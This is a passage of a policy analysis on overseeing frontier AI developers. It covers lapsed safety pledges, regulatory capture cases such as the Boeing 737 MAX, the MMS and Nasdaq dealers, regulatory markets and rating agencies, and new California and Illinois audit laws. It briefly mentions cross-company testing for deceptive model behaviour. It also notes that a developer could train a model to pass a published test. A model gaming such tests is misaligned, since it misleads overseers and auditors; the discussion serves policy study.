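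AI developers' models are similar enough for peers to examine. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's publicly available models for dangerous or deceptive behaviour and published the results. But an INPO team spends two weeks inside a plant, examining how people work and how the equipment performs. For a similar review, a developer would have to let a rival's engineers see its unreleased models, test results and internal disagreements, which are worth far more to a competitor than one utility's maintenance habits are to another.

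INPO can also judge plants by measures such as emergency reactor shutdowns and radiation dose, which mean much the same from year to year. AI has no equivalent because its tests go out of date quickly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Common objections to the comparison are that AI has many more uses, is harder to detect and is developing less predictably, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz answers that the comparison is still useful because we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

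No insurer plays NEIL's role for frontier AI. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks the best way to cover catastrophic risks would be through a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by the developers. A mutual would have reason to inspect its members closely because all of them would pay for one member's disaster. Trout doesn't expect the developers to create this insurer without a legal mandate, so this condition too probably depends on government. Even then, insurance would have limits. Thomas points out that private insurers cover each nuclear plant for only $500 million and the government had to arrange the cover above that.

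The last condition, a regulator in reserve, is partly in place. The European Commission can now restrict or withdraw a model, and the US government has used export controls to force models offline. But export controls do not set out the standard developers have to meet. Philadelphia Electric, by contrast, knew what the NRC required it to do before restarting Peach Bottom. A developer that fears arbitrary action may concentrate on staying in favour with officials rather than on doing well in a peer review.

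### How AI companies have kept their pledges

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and report publicly on what their models could do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned each promise into detailed criteria and scored all 16 companies on whether public evidence showed they had met them.

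OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little above half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Because the scores depend on what companies disclose, a company with good security can score zero if it doesn't disclose it. Outsiders cannot tell such a company from one with poor security, which is a weakness of the commitments. INPO's evaluations are also secret, but other operators take part in them and can see whether a plant's operator has done what it promised.

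At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise, and four others joined later. Each agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, setting limits beyond which it would consider risks intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those limits. Only 12 of the 20 had published a framework by late 2025.

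*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored those 12 on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a company could score low without breaking its commitments. But a company could have scored 52% just by copying the best practices that others in the group had already adopted. INPO is best at spreading good practice among its members, which the AI companies had not done even though their documents were public.

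Several companies have also missed or weakened their own commitments:

- **Google** released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety report, and published a first version about three weeks later. It said that the release was experimental and that the report would come when the model was generally available, although the public could already use it.
- **OpenAI** changed its safety framework in April 2025 so that it could relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. It promised to announce any such change and to stay more cautious than the rival. It also shortened safety testing before release, as Thomas notes. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its tests more efficient.
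- **xAI** published a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would finish a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the new version in August, after releasing its Grok 4 model.
- **Anthropic** had promised not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped this guarantee. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It promised regular public reports on risk instead.

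OpenAI and Anthropic gave similar reasons, both saying that they could not hold to a standard if competitors ignored it. The argument is reasonable for a single company, but it lets each developer use the others' behaviour as an excuse. Nuclear operators seldom had that excuse, because the NRC's minimum standards applied to all of them and INPO asked for more than the NRC required.

The companies did announce most of these changes, and critics can measure companies against their public commitments. Some pledges also led to real work, including the testing agreements with CAISI and the British institute. But the promises were weakest where keeping them would have meant delaying a valuable model.

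Even California's SB 53, which makes large developers follow their published frameworks, would allow a change like Anthropic's. A developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

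## How regulators and self-regulators are captured

Closing that loophole would help only if the body responsible for enforcing the law held developers to it. Firms have good reason to try to influence their overseers, and economists and political scientists have argued for half a century about how often they succeed.

### The routes to capture

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. The article became the standard statement of regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese say in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it never uses the phrase.

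One of Stigler's examples was the quota on oil imports, which he thought cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. That was about $25 a person, too little for most people to campaign over, while a refiner had millions at stake. A small group of producers can also organise more easily than a large, scattered public, a point Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021).

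Stigler estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the oil industry as a rule that limited supply. Established firms preferred the rule because a cash subsidy would have attracted new firms to claim a share. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to keep out new rivals. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the railways.

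Firms can also influence an overseer that depends on them for information. An agency without its own experts has to ask the industry what is dangerous and what a rule would cost, and the industry can choose what to tell it. Officials who hope to work for a firm may be reluctant to offend it, and those who used to work for one may still see problems the way it does. A firm can also gain influence by paying a large share of the overseer's budget.

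Regulators can be captured without bribery. The legal scholar James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators absorb an industry's worldview and come to sincerely believe that helping it serves the public. This is a particular danger in AI, where overseers and developers often come from the same few laboratories and university departments.

### Telling capture from honest agreement

A regulator that agrees with a company may simply think that the company is right. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that commentators often diagnose capture from the result alone. Every rule helps somebody, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. They would require three kinds of evidence:

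- an account of the public interest that critics could test and show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a substantial part of the shift.

This standard rules out some famous evidence. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a client advising against trying to abolish the new federal railway commission, because it would grow more sympathetic to the railways as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it was only a prediction by an interested party. In 1927 the federal radio commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations. Moss and Jonathan Decker found no sign that broadcasters had improperly pressured the commission, and listeners and radio manufacturers had supported the decision too.

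Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, in which regulation is worse than it should be but still better than none, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off without it. If a rule brings benefits worth 100 and costs 40, and industry influence wastes another 30, the public still gains 30, so the capture is weak. It would be strong only if the waste exceeded 60. Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is rare, so the usual remedy should be to repair regulation rather than abolish it.

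In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter add that firms now probably spend more effort on weakening rules than on using them against rivals. They call the weakening of rules corrosive capture. Critics fear both kinds of capture in AI, since a developer could use safety rules to keep out competitors and also try to keep the rules from delaying its own models.

The three-part test is hard to meet because companies rarely record an intention to harm the public, so it will miss some real capture. But it is a useful check in the cases below, where the overseer clearly failed but the reasons are less clear.

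### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX largely through Boeing's own staff. The agency used to appoint engineers at manufacturers to check designs on its behalf, and they reported to the FAA. Under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose the engineers and they reported to its managers. Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 employees, while the FAA office that supervised it had fewer than 50. The FAA at first kept many of the MAX approvals for itself but eventually delegated 87% of the certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector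 general.

Boeing first designed the MCAS software to make small adjustments in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far, and made it depend on a single sensor. FAA test pilots knew of the change, but Boeing did not submit certification documents describing it, and the FAA engineers responsible for approving the design told the inspector general that they had been unaware of it. The officials who decided how much training pilots needed had also been unaware of the change when they agreed, at Boeing's request, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

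The House transportation committee's September 2020 report also described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation. The pilot judged that the result would have been catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of responding Boeing employees who did certification work said they had felt undue pressure. The committee blamed Boeing's secrecy and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, whose managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

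In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

Boeing misled the FAA about MCAS, which it would have had less need to do if it had already captured the agency. The FAA's failure over MCAS seems to have come mostly from its dependence on Boeing for information. There is better evidence of capture in the system that delegates certification work to manufacturers. Manufacturers lobbied for more delegation, and Congress expanded it again in a law signed three weeks before the first 737 MAX crash.

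In December 2020 Congress reversed course and passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about flight-control systems, requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, and penalises companies that interfere with them. The law also protects whistleblowers among manufacturers' staff. The FAA had taken back the final inspection of each new MAX after the worldwide grounding, and it returned part of this work to Boeing only in September 2025. These changes did not solve Boeing's wider problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it.

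An AI regulator that delegated testing to developers would face a similar problem with late changes. A developer can alter a model's safeguards or give it new tools shortly before release, so a certificate would need to identify the exact version tested, and any significant change would require a new report.

### The Minerals Management Service

From 1982 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), an office of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and policed the safety of drilling. A strict safety rule could delay a well and so reduce the revenue the MMS collected. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped.

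The presidential commission on the disaster concluded that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). The commission's co-chair, Bob Graham, said this conflict had consistently led to "revenue trumping safety" (ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*). He also called the regulators "consistently outmatched" and short of in-house expertise (KUNC, 2011).

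The Minerals Management Service (MMS) also had close social and career ties to the oil industry. Inspectors in its Lake Charles office had accepted gifts from oil companies, and their manager explained that they had grown up, hunted and fished with the companies' employees (Time's *The Minerals Management Service*). Danielle Brian of POGO told Congress that one MMS director joined an offshore industry association about 14 months after leaving the agency (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*).

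Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* shows that elected politicians also pushed for drilling. Between 1982 and 1995, MMS officials testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt with offshore regulation, but at only one in the next 14 years. A 1995 law waived royalties on many deep-water leases before the industry had the technology to drill them safely. Presidents Bush and Obama both wanted to open more of the seabed to drilling. In early 2010 Gallup found that Americans put economic growth ahead of the environment by 15 percentage points, whereas in 1990 they had favoured the environment by nearly four to one.

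The worst of the earlier gift scandals had involved a programme of about 50 people in the revenue division, which did not inspect rigs. The commission's investigators found no evidence that ethical lapses had contributed to the blowout, according to Bud's Offshore Energy. MMS put production first, but it is hard to tell how much this was due to the companies' influence and how much to the wishes of Congress and the voters. By Carpenter and Moss's test, capture is plausible here but unproven.

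The Interior Department started to break up the Minerals Management Service a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion and eventually gave its three jobs to separate offices. Carrigan found that this did little to change how the staff worked together. The co-chairs of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling objected that the new divisions still reported to the same official, and the commission called for a regulator with political autonomy and technical expertise. The co-chairs' objection also applies to the federal AI bills, all of which would put the regulator under a commerce secretary whose department promotes American business.

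### The Nasdaq dealers

The clearest of the four cases concerns an SRO. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. A dealer profits from the spread, the gap between the price it pays for a share and the higher price it sells at. Competition should often have pushed the spread down to one eighth, or 12.5 cents.

The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares in 1991 and found that dealers in 70 of them almost never quoted prices in odd eighths, such as $10⅛ or $10⅜. Those dealers quoted in quarters instead, so the spread was at least 25 cents. Dozens of competing dealers seem unlikely to have settled on this habit by chance. Newspapers reported the finding in late May 1994, and almost immediately dealers in Microsoft, Amgen and Cisco began to quote odd eighths. Spreads in those shares fell by nearly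 half.

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, owned the Nasdaq market and regulated its dealers. In August 1996 the SEC reported that dealers had followed a pricing convention and pressured those who broke it. NASD had failed to investigate properly, and large dealers had too much influence over its rules and discipline. It had also been lax with dealers who refused to honour their own quotes, while it pursued small firms whose rapid trading annoyed the dealers.

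This evidence nearly meets all three parts of the test. Narrower spreads were clearly good for investors, the SRO's enforcement favoured the dealers, and the dealers had worked to influence it.

NASD accepted a censure and agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. It separated its regulatory arm from the market and gave outsiders more power on its boards. The dealers paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit by investors, without admitting wrongdoing. In 1997 the SEC made dealers display customers' orders that offered better prices, and spreads fell sharply again. That rule did not depend on NASD's goodwill, because it exposed dealers to competition from their own customers.

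The supervisor could force these reforms through within about two years, which supports the argument for a supervised SRO. But the SEC had been overseeing NASD throughout, and two academics, not the SEC, exposed the problem using public price data. Outsiders have no comparable record of the tests that frontier AI developers run before release.

### Britain replaces its SROs

Public regulators can be captured too, so switching from self-regulation to a public regulator may not cure the problem. Britain made this switch in finance after failures under a 1986 law that had created a group of SROs under a supervising board. One SRO had authorised an investment firm belonging to the publisher Robert Maxwell, who took more than £400 million from his companies' pension funds before his death in 1991. Salespeople at other firms persuaded over a million people to buy private pensions when many would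 have done better in their employers' schemes. The industry eventually paid more than £11 billion in compensation.

In 1997 a new Labour government announced that a single regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), would replace the SROs and take over bank supervision from the Bank of England. The FSA gained its full legal powers in December 2001.

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied heavily on short-term borrowing, ran out of money in September 2007 and suffered Britain's first major bank run in more than a century. The FSA's own auditors concluded that its supervision of the bank had been unacceptable. Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS needed rescuing a year later.

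The law had required the FSA to consider the competitiveness of the City of London, and politicians pressed it not to be strict. In 2005 Prime Minister Tony Blair complained that respectable companies saw the FSA as "hugely inhibiting of efficient business". The FSA's chairman Adair Turner later wrote that its approach had rested on a belief that markets mostly corrected themselves, which is close to what Kwak means by cultural capture. The FSA also had personal links to the banks through James Crosby, its deputy chairman until February 2009, who had run HBOS. He resigned after a former head of risk at HBOS said that Crosby had dismissed him for raising concerns, which Crosby denied.

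The SROs had never supervised banks, so mis-selling is a fairer test of the change of model than these bank failures. When the FSA began regulating sales of payment protection insurance in 2005, banks were already selling it to borrowers who did not need it or could never claim on it, and they continued to do so for years. They have since paid about £38 billion in compensation, more than three times the bill for the pensions scandal, although some of the sales were made before the FSA regulated them.

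Changing the model removed the industry's formal role in governing its overseer but left the political pressure and the shared assumptions in place. Britain split up the FSA in 2013, and in 2023 Parliament gave its successors a secondary objective of promoting competitiveness and growth.

### What AI companies spend on politics

AI companies can afford a great deal of influence. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, on all subjects, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Meta's total was well above the annual funding of CAISI, the government's testing centre.

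Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

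AI money is on both sides, which suggests that the industry is not the united interest group in Stigler's theory. But the companies share some goals, such as having one federal law instead of fifty state ones, and on those issues the public has few organised defenders with comparable funds.

### A dozen rich members

Clark and Hadfield (2020) objected in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that self-regulation lacks political accountability. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. An SRO with only a dozen members would be especially open to its members' influence. Stigler noticed that small firms often do better in a regulated industry than in a free market, because they have votes and political sympathy. Small oil refiners received import quotas equal to about 11% of their daily input, while the largest received about 4%. But he was describing industries with many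 firms, and frontier AI has few small firms to counter the large ones.

Thomas would rely on elected industry seats and a majority of independent governors. He notes that the independent governors would also guard against voting blocs based on cross-ownership. Such blocs are a real concern because Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A more direct remedy would be a rule that every company must declare its stakes in other members and that linked companies share one vote.

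His plan has a weak point at the start. He accepts that each founding developer may need its own seat until membership passes a set number. If the founders wrote the main rules in that period and few companies joined later, the temporary arrangement could shape the body for years.

### Rules that shut out rivals

*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies called for more coordination on safety in September 2026, and that critics replied that the companies partly wanted to protect themselves from smaller competitors. A safety rule can give large firms this protection even if the people who write it mean well. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) notes that proving a drug works and complying with America's 2010 banking reforms both carry high fixed costs, which large firms absorb more easily.

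Thresholds based on computing power or revenue exempt most small developers. Open-weight developers have a different difficulty because they cannot monitor how strangers use a model or withdraw it after release. A rule requiring either would in effect ban open weights. Such a ban could be justified for a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands, but it would look more like Stigler's truck limits if an equally capable closed model with weak safeguards could stay on sale. A fair rule would set the same risk limit for both and let each developer show how it meets that limit. Thomas's publicly funded tests for open-weight models would also help.

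Antitrust law already limits what a private standards body can do to a rival. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The proposal failed by four votes. The steel companies said plastic was unsafe, but in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Court had rejected an engineering society's argument that a ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected public safety.

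An AI body such as SAFA could therefore publish a sound testing standard with little antitrust risk, but an agreement among its founders to delay their models, or to keep a rival's model off the market, would be much harder to defend. In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to let AI companies share information about threats without breaching antitrust law. As Mills describes it, the exemption is narrow and would not obviously cover an agreed delay. Thomas wants a wider exception for safety coordination. Congress would need to draft such an exception carefully, because antitrust suits helped change the Nasdaq dealers' behaviour. It could limit the protection to rules that the supervisor has approved after public comment.

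### A regulator as a political weapon

Political interests, as well as the industry, can capture an AI regulator, for example if a president used it to punish disfavoured companies. Thomas writes that the government lifted its June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models after informal negotiations, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it treated the two companies alike.

Since *Trump v. Slaughter* weakened the independence of federal commissions, Thomas has relied on an SRO's board to resist this kind of pressure. The Nasdaq case shows that an SRO's members can turn enforcement against firms they dislike. Clear standards would help under either form of oversight. If a regulator had to publish the test that an AI model failed and apply it to every comparable model, a company singled out for political reasons could point to the unequal treatment in court.

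### Which remedies work

Little evidence supports **independent board majorities**. Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black found in 2002 that large American companies with more independent boards did not perform better over the long run. The study measured company performance rather than resistance to capture, but it suggests that outsiders who depend on insiders for information may change little. NASD missed Allen Stanford's fraud even with a reformed board. An independent majority would probably do more if it had its own staff and could order inspections without the industry governors' consent.

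**Cooling-off periods** bar officials from joining a firm they oversaw until a year or two after they leave office. The problem they address varies with the job. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues, who followed 336 SEC lawyers across 284 cases, found that those who later joined private firms had mostly been tougher, perhaps because winning cases made them more employable. A ban would also deter some of the scarce experts an AI overseer needs. It makes most sense for senior officials and for people who decide on individual models. Its length matters too, since a one-year ban would not have stopped the MMS director's move.

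**Published reasoning** lets outsiders compare a decision with the evidence. Agencies must already explain their rules and answer comments, but this does not guarantee balance. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found in 2006 that agencies tended to change their proposals to suit business commenters but not others. Moss and Carpenter report that Susan Webb Yackee's later work on transport rules found that state and local officials could act as a counterweight. California and New York could do the same for AI. Courts can strike down a poorly reasoned rule, but they are less useful when a captured overseer does nothing. The overseer should therefore also explain why it allowed a model's release, and publish as much test data as security allows.

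**Whistleblower protection** has better support. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them and the SEC 7%. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards may therefore matter as much as protection from dismissal. An AI law could fund rewards from fines, and it should let employees who distrust the SRO go to the supervisor.

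**Rival overseers** make capture harder, because a firm has to win over more than one. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks, so Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) could compare their ratings of the same bank. The federal examiners were almost twice as likely to lower its rating. For AI, however, dividing a few dozen qualified testers between two overseers could leave both dependent on the developers. Companies must also be unable to choose their overseer. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a more lenient federal regulator in March 2007, less than a year before its losses forced it to sell itself, and Congress later abolished that regulator.

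## Licensed private auditors under government supervision

Countrywide could move to a more lenient regulator because the law let it choose. Some proposals for AI would give every developer a choice of private overseers, in the hope that competition would improve oversight. The government would set the goal, license private bodies to check whether developers meet it, and revoke the licence of any body that was too lenient.

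### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield call this design a regulatory market. They wanted oversight to draw on private money and talent without letting companies set their own goals. Their worked example is commercial drones, and the system would run roughly like this:

1. The government sets the outcome, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. Private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits, devise their own rules and tests for achieving it and apply for a licence.
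3. The law makes every drone operator buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but the operator chooses which one.
4. The private regulators compete for these fees, so one that finds a cheaper way to prevent accidents should win customers.
5. The government monitors the results. If one regulator's customers crash too often, it can restrict, suspend or revoke that regulator's licence.

The last step works only if the government can measure the outcome. Drones crash often enough for officials to compare regulators' records, but AI catastrophes would be rare. If lax oversight led to a disaster once in 20 years on average, a lax regulator would have more than a three in four chance of going five years without one. For frontier AI, the government would have to judge private regulators by the quality of their work, which is much harder.

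Other market designs try to discourage leniency. Under "private governance", as Thomas describes it, developers that join a certified private body gain protection from lawsuits. If one member's safety lapse causes the body to lose its certificate, every member loses that protection, so members have a reason to choose a strict body. Thomas objects that this pressure weakens when a body has few members. Trout prefers insurers, which lose their own money when a customer causes harm, and thinks the alternatives reinvent an existing industry. But he acknowledges that critics have found insurers underpricing risks to win business and encouraging superficial compliance.

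### Rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors paid for ratings until about 1970, when the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. From 1975 the SEC recognised certain agencies, and financial regulations came to rely on their ratings, which gave those agencies a captive market. The SEC had little power to supervise them until 2007.

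Banks that turned mortgages into bonds could show a planned bond to several credit rating agencies and hire whichever offered the best rating. Moody's revenue from rating such complex products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report. An analyst at Standard & Poor's, a rival agency, wrote to a colleague in 2007 that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and 83% of that year's top-rated mortgage securities were later downgraded.

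Some of this was honest error, because the agencies' models relied on data from years when house prices rarely fell nationwide. But Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that competition could also lower standards. As a third agency, Fitch, gained market share in corporate bonds, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less accurately.

This is a problem for regulatory markets, in which developers would also choose and pay their private regulators. Clark and Hadfield discuss the rating agencies as a warning and propose that the government regulate the private regulators directly. That would help, but the commercial pressure would remain. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to new securities, but the final law required only a study, and the SEC never adopted the idea.

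An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that assigning auditors to companies, rather than letting companies choose them, can work. Factories there normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to about half of 473 factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution. Because the researchers made several changes together, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

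### The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

American accountants once policed themselves through peer review, in which one firm examined another's work. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships it controlled. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. A month after the collapse, the accounting firm Deloitte published a peer review in which it approved Andersen's quality controls.

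Congress replaced peer review with the Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. Companies still pay their own auditors, but independent directors, not executives, hire them, and auditors cannot sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The Board inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors sample mostly risky audits and read the working papers to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The Board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

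In 2013 inspectors found too little evidence in just under 30% of the audits they examined at the best of the four largest firms, and in almost half at the worst. More recent figures cover every firm that the Board inspected:

| Year of inspection | Audits with too little evidence |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% |
| 2021 | 34% |
| 2022 | 40% |
| 2023 | 46% |
| 2024 | 39% |

At the four largest US firms, the share of inspected audits with too little evidence fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. These figures overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors seek out audits likely to have problems, and an audit with too little evidence can still reach the right conclusion. Even so, one in five of these firms' inspected audits still fell short after two decades of inspection.

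Foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States provide better evidence that inspection helps, because some governments let the Board inspect them and others refused. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that auditors open to inspection were more willing to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

Firms have also tried to cheat on inspections. KPMG hired former employees of the Accounting Oversight Board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, so its staff could improve the paperwork in advance. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. An AI auditor that learned which tests the government planned to repeat could prepare in the same way.

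The Board's position has weakened. In 2025 House Republicans tried to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the change could not go into a budget bill. The Board's chair resigned that July at the request of the SEC's new chairman. The SEC then cut the Board's 2026 budget by about 9% and appointed a new chair and several new members. Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, the SEC has been able to dismiss members at will, so the Board has little protection from politicians, though it is well protected from the accountants.

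### Gadinis's proposal for an AI standards board

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) argues that after *Trump v. Slaughter* any new AI agency would answer to the White House. He also thinks developers have already built much of what a regulator would demand. Microsoft, for example, has internally reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive uses since 2019, and once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras.

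In Gadinis's view, the companies lack an independent party to confirm that they followed their own procedures. He proposes a written standard for frontier developers and a body of auditors to check each developer against it.

His model is international accounting. Professional bodies set up a committee in London in 1973 to write shared standards, and for 25 years it was, in his words, "a club". The SEC refused to recognise the committee's standards until the committee reformed. In 2001 the standard-setters became full-time, gave up their jobs at accounting firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the standard-setting board, but not the standards themselves. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

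This structure would give a president fewer ways to interfere than a regulator inside the Commerce Department would. But Gadinis's plan still depends on governments applying the kind of pressure they put on the club and on companies. The SEC's refusal pushed the club to reform, and national laws made companies use its standards. Without similar pressure, an AI standards board could remain a club, and the developer with the most to hide could ignore it.

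A written standard would not be enough, because companies can design around it. In Enron's time, accounting rules let a company keep a partnership's debts off its books if outsiders supplied at least 3% of the capital, and Enron designed partnerships to meet that figure. A developer could likewise train a model to do well on a published test. Auditors would need freedom to look beyond the written standard, and an overseer like the Accounting Oversight Board would need to check that they did.

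### California's SB 813 and the Illinois audits

California nearly adopted a regulatory market. The first version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against most injury claims. The attorney general could have revoked a body's licence if it ignored its own plan, its methods became obsolete or a model it had certified caused significant harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) pointed out that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of these bodies, and that applicants would audit their own independence from the industry.

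Legislators then removed most of the bill's force. By May 2025, certification would have created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). A 2026 version would have created a state commission to write safety standards (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). Amendments on 24 August removed both the commission and the state-written standards, according to the Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry group that still opposed the bill.

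| Version of SB 813 | Who oversees the private bodies? | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Certification is a defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Certification creates a presumption of reasonable care |
| July 2026 | New state commission | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| As enacted | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

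Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can gain and lose the status of "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire one. Those that do may pay market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from covered work from that date. OpenAI supported both laws, although it belongs to the Business Software Alliance.

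Thomas criticised an earlier version of SB 813 for giving AI companies no direct role in setting standards and for being voluntary. The final law partly addresses the first complaint by requiring the working groups that identify standards to include engineers from competing AI companies. It is still voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad audit can choose not to commission one.

From 2028, Illinois will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor will report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any failures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3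 million for a later violation.

The Illinois audits will test whether a developer follows the law and its own safety framework, not whether its models are safe. The law requires auditors to use generally accepted auditing standards, but the AI field has no settled standards of its own. Illinois will start requiring audits a year before California has to open its register.

### AI auditing in late 2026 and the SI Force deadline

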